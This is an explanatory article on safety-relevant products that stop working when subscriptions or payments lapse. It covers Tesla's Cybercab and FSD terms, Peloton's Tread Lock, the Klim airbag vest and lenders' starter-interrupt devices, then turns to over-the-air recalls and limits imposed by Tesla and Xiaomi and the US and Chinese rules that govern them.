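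Tesla cannot easily make this argument itself, however, because its subscription agreement describes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as engineered to improve "safety and convenience". Either the system does improve safety, and Tesla is charging monthly for a safety function, as its critics complain, or it doesn't, and subscribers are paying partly for a benefit they don't get.

### What happens when a Tesla owner stops paying

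Under the US subscription agreement, Tesla may suspend or cancel the service if the customer uses it in an unauthorised or inappropriate way or stops paying. It may change the price with one month's notice, and the features are "subject to change". Disputes go to arbitration unless the customer opts out in writing within 30 days of signing. In a dispute, Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment, currently $99, though it is unclear whether an arbitrator would hold an injured driver to that limit.

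The agreement does not require Tesla to warn customers before suspending the service for non-payment, and it does not rule out a suspension in the middle of a drive. Tesla's Irish agreement allows it to suspend the function after a failed payment only once it has given the customer notice. The matching sentence in the United Arab Emirates version has no such condition and lets Tesla suspend the function "until payment is made". If the software can wait for a notice period in Ireland, it could also do so in the United States.

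A customer who cancels is better off than one whose card is declined, which may come as a surprise. Tesla does not refund the rest of the month after a cancellation, and Teslarati reported that the function can stay on, so the driver can plan for losing it. In both cases, the agreement requires the driver to keep both hands on the wheel, so a driver using the supervised system should be ready to take over when it stops. Some drivers will not be alert, however, and for them an unannounced cut-off would be more dangerous than never having had the system.

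Other American carmakers charge less and usually let the buyer choose between a monthly fee and a single payment. Rivian, an electric carmaker, announced its Autonomy+ package in December 2025 at $49.99 a month or $2,500 once, nearly the same as Ford's prices for BlueCruise. GM has charged about $25 a month for Super Cruise after the three years included with the car. These are hands-free systems for mapped or clearly marked roads, while Tesla's also drives on city streets, which explains part of the price difference. Tesla has not offered a one-time purchase since February, and New York's 2026 law on vehicle subscriptions does not require one because it exempts driver assistance.

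### The Cybercab, which does not move without a subscription

Tesla designed the Cybercab as a robotaxi. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide*, written for fire and rescue crews, describes a two-seat car that normally has no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Tesla rates the car at level 4 on the scale of SAE, an engineering standards body, which means the car drives itself within set limits and nobody inside has to be ready to take over. Musk told investors in January 2026 that "this car either drives itself or it does not drive" (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2026).

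On 13 November 2026 Tesla announced that it was inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for personal use. The car costs $29,990 before taxes. Buyers must pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and take out an Autonomy Subscription at $299 a month, with the first month included. Potter calculates in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory* that the total over ten years is about $65,600, so the subscription costs more than the car. Deliveries are due to start in Austin in December. Musk has called the fee "too high" and suggested about $115, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026), but the order page still showed $299.

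TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026) points out that a Cybercab owner who cancels the $99 monthly plan, or whose account Tesla suspends, can't use the car on public roads. Owners of other Teslas can cancel and keep driving. Tesla can raise the monthly price with 30 days' notice, and an owner who keeps using the car after the rules change has accepted the new ones. An owner who refuses can cancel, but would be left with a $29,990 car they can't use on public roads.

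*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes purchase agreements that require the owner to get Tesla's permission before selling or transferring the car. An owner who sells without permission faces a penalty of at least $50,000, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. The owner generally can't lend the car to anyone without riding along, unless Tesla allows an exception through its app. A partner who needs to get to hospital while the owner is away would depend on that exception.

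Tesla also decides where the car may go. At present it may drive in parts of Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Tesla can change these areas, and the map for private owners may differ from the one for its own taxis. Tesla may have good safety reasons to shrink an area, for instance if the software handles a particular junction badly, and it should act quickly when it finds such a problem. But if Tesla removes an owner's street from the map, he loses the use of the car just as he would if he hadn't paid, and he still owes the subscription unless he cancels it.

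Tesla can also suspend autonomous driving for breaches of the agreement. Repeated safety or misuse violations can lead to a one-week block, according to *Cybercab kaufen* (Schock, 2026), a German summary of reporting by Teslarati. This is a mild penalty in an ordinary Tesla, which the owner can still drive manually, but a Cybercab would be unusable for the week.

The accounts by Muller, Potter and EconoTimes describe no term that covers a subscription ending while someone is riding in the car. A level 4 system has to be able to reach a safe stop without human help, so a cut-off during a trip should at worst end with the car parked somewhere. The location could matter a good deal at night or in extreme heat, and the passenger has no pedals with which to move the car. The same subscription also pays for connectivity, remote support and roadside assistance, so the passenger may lose access to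 help as well. Tesla could remove most of this risk by promising to finish any trip under way and then drive the car home.

Insurance and regulatory compliance are also unsettled as the first deliveries approach. Owners must buy their own insurance although Tesla's software does all the driving, and Muller found it unclear which insurers will cover such a car or how they and Tesla would divide the liability after a crash. NHTSA is examining Tesla's certification that a car without the usual controls meets federal safety standards. *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the agency demanded answers from the company two months before the sale began. If NHTSA decides against Tesla, private owners might have to keep their cars parked even though they have paid every month.

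## Treadmills, airbag vests and financed cars that stop when a payment is missed

A car that can't be driven without a subscription is new, but sellers and lenders were already shutting down whole products when customers didn't pay. In June 2021 Peloton, which makes exercise machines, updated its treadmills so that the belt would not move for an owner without a $39.99 monthly membership. A few weeks earlier, motorcyclists had learned that a new airbag vest would not inflate if the rider's subscription had lapsed. Since at least 2006, American car lenders have used devices that keep a borrower's car from starting after a missed payment.

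### Peloton's passcode lock

In 2018 Peloton began selling the Tread+, a home treadmill that cost about $4,295. On 17 April 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) told people with small children or pets to stop using it, because the agency knew of 39 incidents, one of them fatal. Peloton replied that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the treadmill was safe for people who followed the instructions.

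Peloton recalled the machines, about 125,000 in all, less than three weeks later. By then it had received 72 reports of people, pets or objects going under the rear of the treadmill, according to CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). A child was hurt in 29 of those cases, with injuries that included broken bones and third-degree abrasions. The child who died was six. Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised for having resisted the recall, according to Foster's *Peloton recalls treadmills following child's death, numerous injuries* (2021).

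Owners could return the treadmill for a full refund or keep it. For those who kept it, Peloton offered to move it to a room that children and pets couldn't enter. It also promised software that would lock the treadmill after each use until someone entered a four-digit passcode, and delivered this feature, called Tread Lock, by update.

Before Tread Lock, Peloton owners who didn't want classes could press "Just Run" and use the machine as an ordinary treadmill for free. Tread Lock required a passcode for that mode too, and the passcode came only with the paid membership, according to SlashGear's *Peloton Made A Free Feature Subscription-Only To Address Safety Concerns*. Owners now had to pay about $480 a year to run at all. On 21 June 2021 Brianna Wu, a game developer, complained about this on Twitter and asked reporters to cover it.

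Peloton was already giving Tread+ owners three free months, which postponed the fee. The fan site Pelo Buddy published a message in which support staff confirmed that "Just Run" no longer worked without a membership, said they had no date for a fix, and offered to take the treadmill back. By 22 June Peloton had told PC Magazine that it would restore the free mode, according to TechRadar's *Peloton treadmills lose one of their most popular free features*. Since support staff were talking about a fix, Peloton may have built the lock into its membership software because that was the quickest way to release it.

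A treadmill that won't start can't pull a child under it, so the missing payment left the machine in its safest state, though the owner lost the use of something he had paid for. Still, the fee could have weakened the remedy by giving owners a reason to put off the update. Any who were able to do so would have kept a treadmill without a lock.

The lock also dealt with only part of the danger. CPSC had warned in April that at least one incident seemed to have happened while a parent was running, when the machine would have been unlocked anyway. CPSC's *Peloton Tread Rear Guard Repair Approved* describes the later mechanical repair, a rear guard that pivots away when it touches a person or object, cuts the power and slows the belt. By then the count had reached 90 injuries and one death. Peloton supplied and installed the guard for free, with deliveries due from autumn 2023. The guard protects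 a child while someone is running, and it works without an account.

### The airbag vest

The Klim Ai-1 is a vest that motorcyclists wear under a jacket. In a crash, a gas cartridge inflates it around the chest, abdomen, spine and neck. A cord between the rider and the motorcycle triggers many airbag vests, but the Ai-1 uses a removable electronic unit, the In&box, from In&motion. Its sensors track the rider's movements, and an algorithm uses them to detect the start of a crash. Cycle Gear's *Klim Ai-1 Airbag Vest* lists a combined detection and inflation time of under 60 milliseconds. The companies tuned the algorithm on more than 12 million miles of riding and over 700 real inflations, according to RevZilla's *Klim Ai-1 Airbag Vest*.

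The vest cost $400 in 2021 and came with the unit, which did not work until the buyer activated it through a phone app. According to Hackaday's *Do You Really Own It* (2021), activation cost another $400 once, $12 a month or $120 a year. RevZilla warned buyers on its product page that the airbag was "non-operational" without the service.

Subscribers lease the unit for $120 a year and get a new one after three years. In&motion also says it keeps improving the algorithm with data from riders. Three years of payments come to $360, less than the one-time price, so the subscription is reasonable value. According to the dealer Adventure Moto's *Klim Ai-1 Rally Airbag Vest Subscription FAQ*, Klim offers the subscription to lower the upfront cost of an airbag vest.

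The same page describes what happens when the money stops:

- In&motion warns the rider 30 days before a payment card expires.
- After a missed payment the airbag works normally for another 30 days, and the rider gets notifications.
- After that the unit stops detecting crashes. The rider can't switch it to its ready state, and its LED lights show that it is inactive.
- If the 30 days run out during a ride, the vest stays on until the ride is over.

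Klim published terms like these on its website after the subscription drew criticism, according to webBikeWorld's *Klim Airbag Vest Runs on Questionable Subscription Policy*. Top Gear Philippines (2021) quoted Klim's defence that the vest does not "trick" anyone into thinking it is active, and that a rider who ignores the lights can't expect it to work.

That is a fair answer to the worry about a sudden cut-off, and Klim's terms are much clearer on this than Tesla's American subscription agreement, which doesn't rule out a suspension in the middle of a drive. The answer is weaker for a rider in a hurry, because an inactive vest weighs and fits the same as an active one. The lights are on a unit inside the vest, which goes under a jacket, so the rider has to check them before putting the jacket on.

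Jalopnik's *This Dystopian Biker Airbag Crash Vest Only Saves Your Ass* proposed letting the vest inflate anyway and billing the rider afterwards for the unpaid months. In&motion would lose some revenue, because riders who never crashed could stop paying and keep their protection. But the company leases the unit, so it could ask for the unit back or pursue the debt, and the rider would stay protected in the meantime.

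In&motion's present terms keep the same structure, with a lease plan called Revolution and an ownership plan called Classic. Its US price page, *Memberships and formulas*, shows the 2021 prices unchanged. According to the company's *How to buy the In&box if I have a Revolution formula?*, a subscriber can buy the unit at any time, at a price that falls every six months. Owners make no monthly payments. In&motion has also added a call to emergency services after the airbag inflates, but only for riders with French, Belgian or Italian phone numbers, according to its *Choose your plan*.

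A bank direct debit can take 10 to 14 days to clear, and the airbag keeps working during that time. According to In&motion's *How can I update my payment method?*, a rider who has changed their payment details must then connect the unit to the app, or synchronise it, before the change takes effect on the device. A rider who notices the warning light in a car park therefore can't count on payment alone to turn the airbag back on, and also needs a phone and probably a data connection.

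### Cars that lenders can keep from starting

Rashida Redd, a mother of five in Pennsylvania, filed for bankruptcy after medical bills for her husband's open-heart surgery. A dealer then leased her a three-year-old Pontiac on condition that it had a *starter-interrupt device*, which would keep the engine from starting if she missed her $94 weekly payment. The Los Angeles Times article *For Some High-Risk Auto Buyers, Repo Man Is a High-Tech Gadget* described the device as a box the size of a cigarette pack under the dashboard that flashed green if she had paid on time.

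*Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (Atta-Krah, 2016) describes how lenders use a device to stop a financed car from starting when a payment is missed. The lender records each payment on the device maker's website, which generates a code. The borrower types the code into a small remote control, which lets the car start until the next due date. As that date approaches, the device flashes and beeps. Lenders typically also give borrowers an emergency code that lets the car start for 24 hours. Newer devices let the lender block the starter remotely, and many include GPS so that the lender can find and repossess the car.

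According to Electronic Design's *Technology comes for the repo man*, Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported in The New York Times in September 2014 that lenders had put remote shutoff devices in about two million vehicles. Lenders used the devices in about a quarter of subprime car loans, which go to people with poor credit. CBS News' *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine* reported that a lender could disable a car when the borrower was one day late.

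Atta-Krah retells one of the newspaper's cases, in which a single mother in Las Vegas needed to take her ten-year-old daughter, who had asthma and a fever of 103.5°F, to the emergency room in March 2014. She was three days behind on her car payment, and the lender had disabled the car. She would have had to pay more than $389 to start it, and she did not have the money that morning. Other borrowers told the newspaper that lenders had stranded them in dangerous neighbourhoods.

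Erin Hayes, who lived near Raleigh, North Carolina, did not know her Kia had a device that let her lender disable it until the car beeped and would not start outside her workplace in 2013. She had forgotten a payment, and the lender turned the car on for an hour and said it would disable the car again unless she paid by then, according to her account in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018).

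### Can the devices stop a moving car?

T. Candice Smith told Nevada's legislature in 2013 that her steering wheel locked and her car shut off on Interstate 15, and that she barely reached the left shoulder. Other borrowers said their cars had shut off while idling at traffic lights.

Device makers deny that a lender can stop a moving vehicle. An industry lawyer complained in the trade magazine Auto Dealer Today that one woman's allegation had been repeated until it was treated as fact, without "a single verified instance" of this happening. Auto Remarketing's *PassTime Refutes Shut-Off Allegations Made in New York Times Story* reported that PassTime, one of the largest makers, sent dealers a memo defending its devices.

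The makers are mostly right about the engineering. An engine needs the starter only to get going, so a device that interrupts only the starter circuit can't stop a running engine. But a law firm that works for the industry, cited by Atta-Krah, made this promise only for devices the lender has properly installed, and not all used-car dealers wire carefully. Colorado's legislators prohibited disabling a car when doing so would endanger the people in it, for instance while it is moving.

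A correctly installed device can still leave someone in a dangerous place. If the engine stalls at a junction after the lender has sent the signal, the driver can't restart it. Crootof's *Introducing the Internet of Torts* mentions reports of cars disabled in intersections and adds that the other driver, not the lender, would usually count as the direct cause of the crash. The New Economy's *Loan providers to punish late payers through car disablement* reports that one supplier, Lender Systems, advised its customers to disable cars in the early morning, when they are normally parked at home. That makes a stall at a junction less likely, but a parent may still need the car to get medical care for a sick child.

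### Borrowers who had paid

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal agency, found that companies collecting car loans were also activating the devices against borrowers who were up to date on their payments, because of errors in the companies' internal systems. Its *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) describes cars that would not start and others that beeped at every start for several days. The agency classed this as an unfair practice, since the borrowers could do nothing to prevent it.

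In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued USASF Servicing, which handled loans for a chain of used-car dealers in the south-eastern United States. The company's procedure was to sound warnings for the first four days after a missed payment and disable the car on the fifth, unless the borrower had promised to pay. The complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), alleges that since 2016 the company had wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and sent more than 71,000 false warnings. According to the complaint, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay in at least 5,200 of the shutdowns, and USASF had explicitly promised not to disable the car in about 1,500 others.

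USASF admitted the errors to the agency and blamed them on programming faults, miscommunication between systems and human error. It then filed for bankruptcy and never answered the lawsuit, so the court ruled by default. In November 2024 the judge ordered a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief for consumers, according to CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Those sums also cover double billing, withheld refunds and wrongful repossessions. Because the company is bankrupt, it may not be able to pay them in full.

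The CFPB learned the scale of this by examining the industry and demanding records. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) warned that the agency might dismantle much of its supervision of car lending.

### Notice rules and the case for the devices

Section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions in the United States, lets a lender repossess a car or "render the collateral unusable" without going to court, as the law review article *Pump the Brakes* explains. North Carolina has no law on devices that disable cars remotely, but its justice department told Pew that the state's repossession law allows a lender to disable a car after missed payments.

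By late 2018 only about half a dozen states had specific rules for devices that let lenders shut down financed cars, according to Pew. All required the lender to tell the borrower about the device. Most called for 24 or 48 hours' notice before a shutdown, and many added a grace period or an emergency override. New York required disclosure by certified mail, and Connecticut required 15 days' notice. Atta-Krah thinks California's law is the best model despite its faults, but its maximum fine was $1,000, about two and a half payments on Atta-Krah's example loan of $387 a month.

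Lenders argue that without the devices many of their customers would get no car at all. A car can determine whether someone has a job, or can take a better one across town instead of one on the bus route, according to another article in Auto Dealer Today. Michael Guerrero, a lawyer who advises lenders, told Pew that a remote shutdown is also cheaper than repossession and easier to undo, because the car starts again as soon as the borrower catches up. In a 2012 survey of 164 businesses that used the devices, 78% said the devices gave them more flexibility in granting credit. The survey recorded lenders' opinions and did not measure how many borrowers got a loan, or a cheaper one, because of the devices.

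Atta-Krah objects that the device doesn't show whether a borrower can afford the loan. A lender who relies on it may approve people who are bound to fall behind. Sophia Romero, a legal aid lawyer in Nevada, found that many of her clients' paydays did not match their due dates, so their cars "were off most of the time" and they couldn't get to work to earn the money.

Even if the lenders are right about access to credit, their argument only supports having the device in the car. A lender can give two days' notice and a free day of driving in an emergency and still keep nearly all of the device's benefit, because the borrower still has to pay and the lender still knows where the car is.

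### Ford sells the block to the owner

In July 2026, Carscoops' *Ford Put Its Kill Switch Behind A $7.99 A Month Paywall* described a similar function that the owner controls. Ford's Start Inhibit comes with an optional security package on some recent F-150 and Super Duty pickups, the 2026 Expedition, the Bronco Sport and the Mustang Mach-E. The package is free for the first year, then costs $7.99 a month in the United States or C$9.99 in Canada.

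The owner gets a phone alert when someone opens, starts or moves the car. An owner who suspects a thief can block the next start, and the car will then stay off until the driver types a code from the owner's app into the dashboard screen. Once the owner has reported a theft to the police, Ford's call centre can also block the next start, and subscribers can ask Ford to send the car's location to the police. The system does not cut the power while the car is moving.

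A car whose owner misses a payment to Ford still starts normally, unlike one that a lender disables after a missed payment. But a thief can start it too, and an owner who let the package lapse after the free year could be in Taylor Shepherd's position, needing location data that Ford sells only to subscribers.

### Where each product fails

The three products that stop working do so at different moments and give different warnings.

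| | Peloton Tread+, June 2021 | Klim airbag vest | Starter-interrupt device |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a missed payment | The belt won't move | The airbag won't inflate | The engine won't start |
| During use | No cut-off reported | Never, under the published terms | Makers say never, some drivers disagree |
| Warning | Many owners learned of the change from the update | Notifications for 30 days, then LED lights | Beeps, with advance notice required in some states |
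| Emergency override | None | None after the grace period | Often a 24-hour code, which may not work |

The treadmill caused the least danger because a stopped treadmill is safe and nobody urgently needs one. A car that won't start is usually safe in a driveway, but it is dangerous in an emergency, such as when a child can't breathe. An airbag vest that won't inflate is never safer than one that will, although the rider can still decide not to ride.

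The vest is also the only one of the three that can fail without the user noticing. A driver whose car won't start knows at once and can call an ambulance or a neighbour, but a rider who has missed the vest's warning lights finds out only in a crash. The vest's warning therefore has to be much harder to miss than the car's, and a light on a unit under a jacket is a poor choice. A loud tone when the rider switches on the unit would be cheap to add.

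The override matters more for the car, and the existing ones depend too much on the lender. Some borrowers complained that their emergency codes did not work or that they got only one a month, according to a Slate report that Atta-Krah cites. Hayes got her hour because someone at the lender agreed. The USASF borrowers had a promise, but the company's systems disabled their cars anyway. An override stored in the car, which the driver could use for a day without calling anyone, would still work when the lender's office is closed or its records are wrong.

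## Recalls and limits sent over the air

Carmakers can repair cars remotely after selling them, and they sometimes restrict cars this way because a function looks dangerous or drivers misuse it. In 2019 Tesla reduced the range of some older cars after a series of battery fires. In December 2023 it began updating about two million American cars to make drivers pay more attention while using Autosteer. In 2025 the Chinese company Xiaomi cut the power of its fastest car by about 40%, then backed down when owners protested.

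### When a US carmaker has to fix a car

The federal vehicle safety law, in Title 49 of the US Code, defines a defect to include any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. The carmaker has to act if the defect creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, injuries or deaths. Software can meet that test, and so can a function that works as its engineers intended if its design makes dangerous misuse likely.

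A carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA and the owners and fix the car. NHTSA says this can mean repairing the car, replacing it or, in rare cases, buying it back. The fix is free for 15 years after the car's first sale, even if the owner has let every paid service lapse. New York's 2026 law on vehicle subscriptions also forbids charging for defect repairs.

When a carmaker disputes a defect, NHTSA investigates in stages, first with a preliminary evaluation and then, if the evidence warrants it, with an engineering analysis. If the agency then finds a defect and the company still won't recall the cars, a panel considers whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. Tesla's Autopilot case ended before it reached a panel.

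### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, excludes 489 of them because there was too little data, the other driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

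In all 13 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, according to NHTSA's detailed analysis, reproduced in autoevolution's *NHTSA opens recall query into Tesla Autopilot safety concerns following software update*. An attentive driver would have had time to brake or steer away, or at least to reduce the impact.

NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design. The system was easy to turn on and took firm control of the car, which encouraged drivers to trust it, but its checks on whether they were watching the road were weak. The agency called the result a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

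In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla wrote that it was "not concurring" with this analysis but would recall the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. It described the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autosteer built up to 7 December 2023, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect.

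The remedy was a free over-the-air update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. With this setting on, a driver who nudges the steering wheel by accident cancels both the steering and the cruise control, and the car slows noticeably.
- Away from motorways, Autopilot became stricter about attention as the car approached traffic lights and stop signs.
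- It monitored the driver more closely just after being turned on.
- Drivers whom the system had forcibly disengaged three or five times, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera, lost Autopilot for a week.
- On the Model 3 and Model Y, the warning text became larger and moved up the screen.

The first change addresses a hazard in the older design. When a driver accidentally overrode the steering, Autosteer stopped but cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA had counted 111 crashes in which a driver left the road after accidentally turning Autosteer off.

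Tesla wrote in the recall report that ordinary Autosteer is designed for controlled-access highways, but the second change let drivers keep using it on other roads under tighter supervision. Tesla could have blocked it there instead. Owners, who had paid for the function and were used to having it on more roads, would have lost much more, but the limit would not have depended on a warning to make an inattentive driver look up.

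### Twenty crashes after the update

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another one into whether the remedy worked. In NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it cited crashes in updated cars and its own tests. It had found 20 such crashes, of the same kinds as before:

| Crash type | Original investigation | Cars with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 9 |
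| Car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer by accident | 111 | 5 |

The mix of crashes is almost the same in both columns. A remedy that dealt well with one type of crash should have made that type rarer relative to the others, and there is no sign of that here, though twenty crashes are too few to prove much. The totals can't show whether the crash rate fell, because they cover very different distances driven. NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage with and without the update so that it could compare the rates.

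The five drivers in the last row probably weren't using the one-pull setting, since it should have stopped cruise control along with Autosteer. Tesla left the setting off in cars already on the road that received the update, so owners had to find it in a menu. NHTSA also found that a driver could turn it off again while driving.

NHTSA's testers also covered the cabin camera in cars with and without the update and found no difference in when the warnings began. After the recall, Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring that follows engagement, and NHTSA wanted to know why. An owner could not easily have noticed that change or known whether it made the fix weaker or stronger.

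Tesla sent the fix over the air, so no owner had to visit a workshop. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had fixed 1,821,966 cars by its first report, in May 2024, and 2,007,492, or almost 99%, by January 2026. This completion rate doesn't show whether the update made the cars safer.

NHTSA does not seem to have reached a conclusion in its follow-up inquiry. RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a copy of the agency's case list saved in spring 2026, shows the inquiry still open two years after it began.

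People have died in crashes while a Tesla driver-assistance system was on. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*, matched a fatal crash on a Missouri interstate in April 2025 to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The 2024 Model Y was doing 73 mph in a 70 mph zone when it left the road and hit a guardrail. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, did the same for a New Jersey crash in August 2026, in which a 2021 Model Y crossed the median and killed Phillip Eastman, who was driving the other way. Police had said the driver lost control.

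These reports don't establish that the system caused either crash. Carmakers must report serious crashes if driver assistance was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over. It is also unclear whether the drivers were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and the follow-up inquiry excludes Full Self-Driving. Tesla could answer both questions from its own data, but it redacted the narrative of the Missouri crash, and the New Jersey report has redactions too. NHTSA is investigating Full Self-Driving in a separate engineering analysis, which covers more than three million cars and began with nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal.

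### Fixes that never became recalls

Before the recall, NHTSA had pointed out to Tesla that cars on Autopilot were skidding on wet roads and crashing at high speed in turn lanes. Tesla released updates for both problems but left the updates out of the recall. In its 2024 letter, the agency also asked Tesla for its technical or legal reasons for doing so.

It had asked much the same question in October 2021, after Tesla improved how Autopilot detects emergency lights at night. In a letter quoted by Teslarati, it reminded the company that manufacturers must by law start a recall when they determine that their vehicles have a safety defect. Teslarati sided with Tesla and described the update as a proactive improvement, not a response to a defect. That argument has some merit, because carmakers improve their software constantly, and some would hold improvements back if each one counted as an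 admission of a defect.

But a recall, unlike an ordinary update, requires the company to describe the defect publicly, write to owners and report how many cars it has fixed, and it lets NHTSA check whether the fix worked. Everything known about the 20 later crashes comes from such a check. When the remedy is software that the company is going to send anyway, a recall adds little work.

NHTSA does not always insist on a recall. It investigated Smart Summon, which lets a Tesla owner move a parked car with a phone app, and closed the case after six over-the-air updates. One, in February 2025, helped cars react to moving gates. The agency said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect, according to Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026).

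In a petition that NHTSA began reviewing in October 2026, the petitioner alleges that Ford knew why 7.3-litre engines in some of its vans and trucks were failing at motorway speeds, and that it released software to raise the idle speed without filing a recall or telling owners. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate.

Waymo filed a recall after some of its driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, but the fix may have failed. The company had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. Most of the incidents that NHTSA later identified happened after the update was complete. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into the fix.

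### Tesla's 2019 battery limit

In spring 2019 a parked Model S caught fire in a Shanghai garage, and a few weeks later another burned in Hong Kong. In May Tesla announced an update changing the charging and temperature settings of the Model S and Model X "out of an abundance of caution". HotHardware's *Tesla To Pay Paltry $1.5 Million Settlement* reprints the statement, in which Tesla said the change would help protect the battery and make it last longer.

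Some owners then found that their cars could not go as far on a full charge. David Rasmussen's Model S dropped from 247 miles to 217, a loss of 12%, according to Lieff Cabraser, the law firm that represented him. The firm put the loss for affected cars at 20 to 40 miles. Rasmussen's car was under warranty, but Tesla refused to replace the battery. He sued in August 2019.

The next month a lawyer, Edward Chen, petitioned NHTSA to investigate. He argued that Tesla was using the updates to deal with a fire risk, and so was repairing a defect it had not declared. The Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) lists the five fires he cited, from June 2018 to July 2019.

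NHTSA refused two years later. It found a pattern of fires in China in cars that had recently used Tesla's fast chargers, but no similar fires in the United States, CBS News reported. The three fires outside China either did not start in the battery or did not follow fast charging. The agency called battery fires without a crash "rare events".

American owners had lost range to a precaution against a danger that the regulator had seen only in China. The precaution may still have been sensible, since Tesla had to decide in May 2019 without knowing how many more cars would burn, and a battery fire in a garage can kill a sleeping family. But that does not explain why the owners should bear the loss. If Tesla had called the problem a defect, it would have owed them a free remedy. Because it treated the change as an ordinary update, they got no compensation until they went to court.

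Tesla settled for $1.5 million, or about $625 per owner, over a 2019 update that lowered the maximum battery voltage of 1,743 Model S cars. By the time of the settlement, it had restored full voltage in most of them through later updates and replaced a few dozen batteries. According to *Class Action*, a case summary on ClassAction.org, Tesla also agreed to run diagnostic software that warns owners of certain battery problems. The court gave final approval in June 2022. One owner objected that the settlement did not address lost range. In *Rasmussen v. Tesla, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2022), the judge overruled him because the case was about maximum voltage, although voltage matters to most drivers mainly because it affects range.

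### Xiaomi's power limit and China's rules

Xiaomi launched the SU7 Ultra, an electric saloon, in February 2025 for 529,900 yuan, or about $73,000. It advertised the car with 1,548 horsepower and a time of under two seconds from 0 to 100 km/h. Around the start of May, Xiaomi released an update that limited the car to about 900 horsepower until the owner drove a qualifying lap time at an approved racetrack. The update also made drivers wait about a minute before using launch control, which gives the fastest start from a standstill.

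Xiaomi justified the limit, which owners could lift by driving a fast lap on an approved track, as a safety measure. Few people have driven anything with 1,500 horsepower, and a mistake with that much power can kill pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to the risk. Testing drivers' skill before allowing full power is reasonable, much like the graded licences that many countries require for motorcycles. But Xiaomi introduced the test after people had bought the car for its power, and owners who lived far from an approved track would have had to travel to recover what they had already paid for. A fast lap is also weak evidence of how somebody drives on a public road.

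Owners protested online. Within days Xiaomi stopped the update, promised to restore full power to cars that had already installed it and said it would be more open about such changes. Xiaomi owners got their power back far sooner than Tesla owners got back their range, but the safety concern was left unaddressed. Xiaomi could have kept a limit as the default and let drivers lift it at the start of a trip. China's public security ministry proposed a similar default in November 2025. Under its draft standard, a passenger car would start in a mode that takes at least five seconds to reach 100 km/h, and the driver would have to choose a faster one.

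In February 2025 China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers to register software updates with the government before sending them, and to file a recall when an update removes a defect. Carmakers must also get approval for any update that changes a car's approved technical specifications. A month later three students died when a standard Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. In April the ministry told carmakers to stop testing unfinished driver assistance on customers and to send updates less often.

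A mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new types of car since January 2026. The carmaker must tell the user about an update and get confirmation before installing it, which should make a surprise like Xiaomi's less likely. The standard also covers updates that reduce how far a battery can be charged, which Chinese owners call "locking" the battery. But consent protects owners less if the only alternative is to keep software with a known fire risk, and neither the standard nor the February notice sets compensation for lost range or power.

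China has also tightened its battery rules. Since July 2026, new types of battery pack have had to go two hours without catching fire or exploding after a single cell overheats uncontrollably. Carmakers should have less reason to cut a car's range after sale if its pack passes.

### The ban on disabling required equipment

US law has one rule aimed directly at switching off safety equipment, 49 U.S.C. 30122. A manufacturer, distributor, dealer, rental company or repair business may not knowingly make inoperative any device or design element installed to comply with a federal safety standard. The rule does not apply if the company reasonably believes nobody will use the vehicle while the device is off, other than for testing during a repair.

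A federal standard requires rearview cameras in new cars, so a carmaker that switched one off because the owner had missed a payment would break the law. If a camera fails by accident, the recall rules apply instead. In August 2026 Stellantis recalled 848,511 American vehicles because radio software could hide the camera image, and it is sending the fix over the air, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation*.

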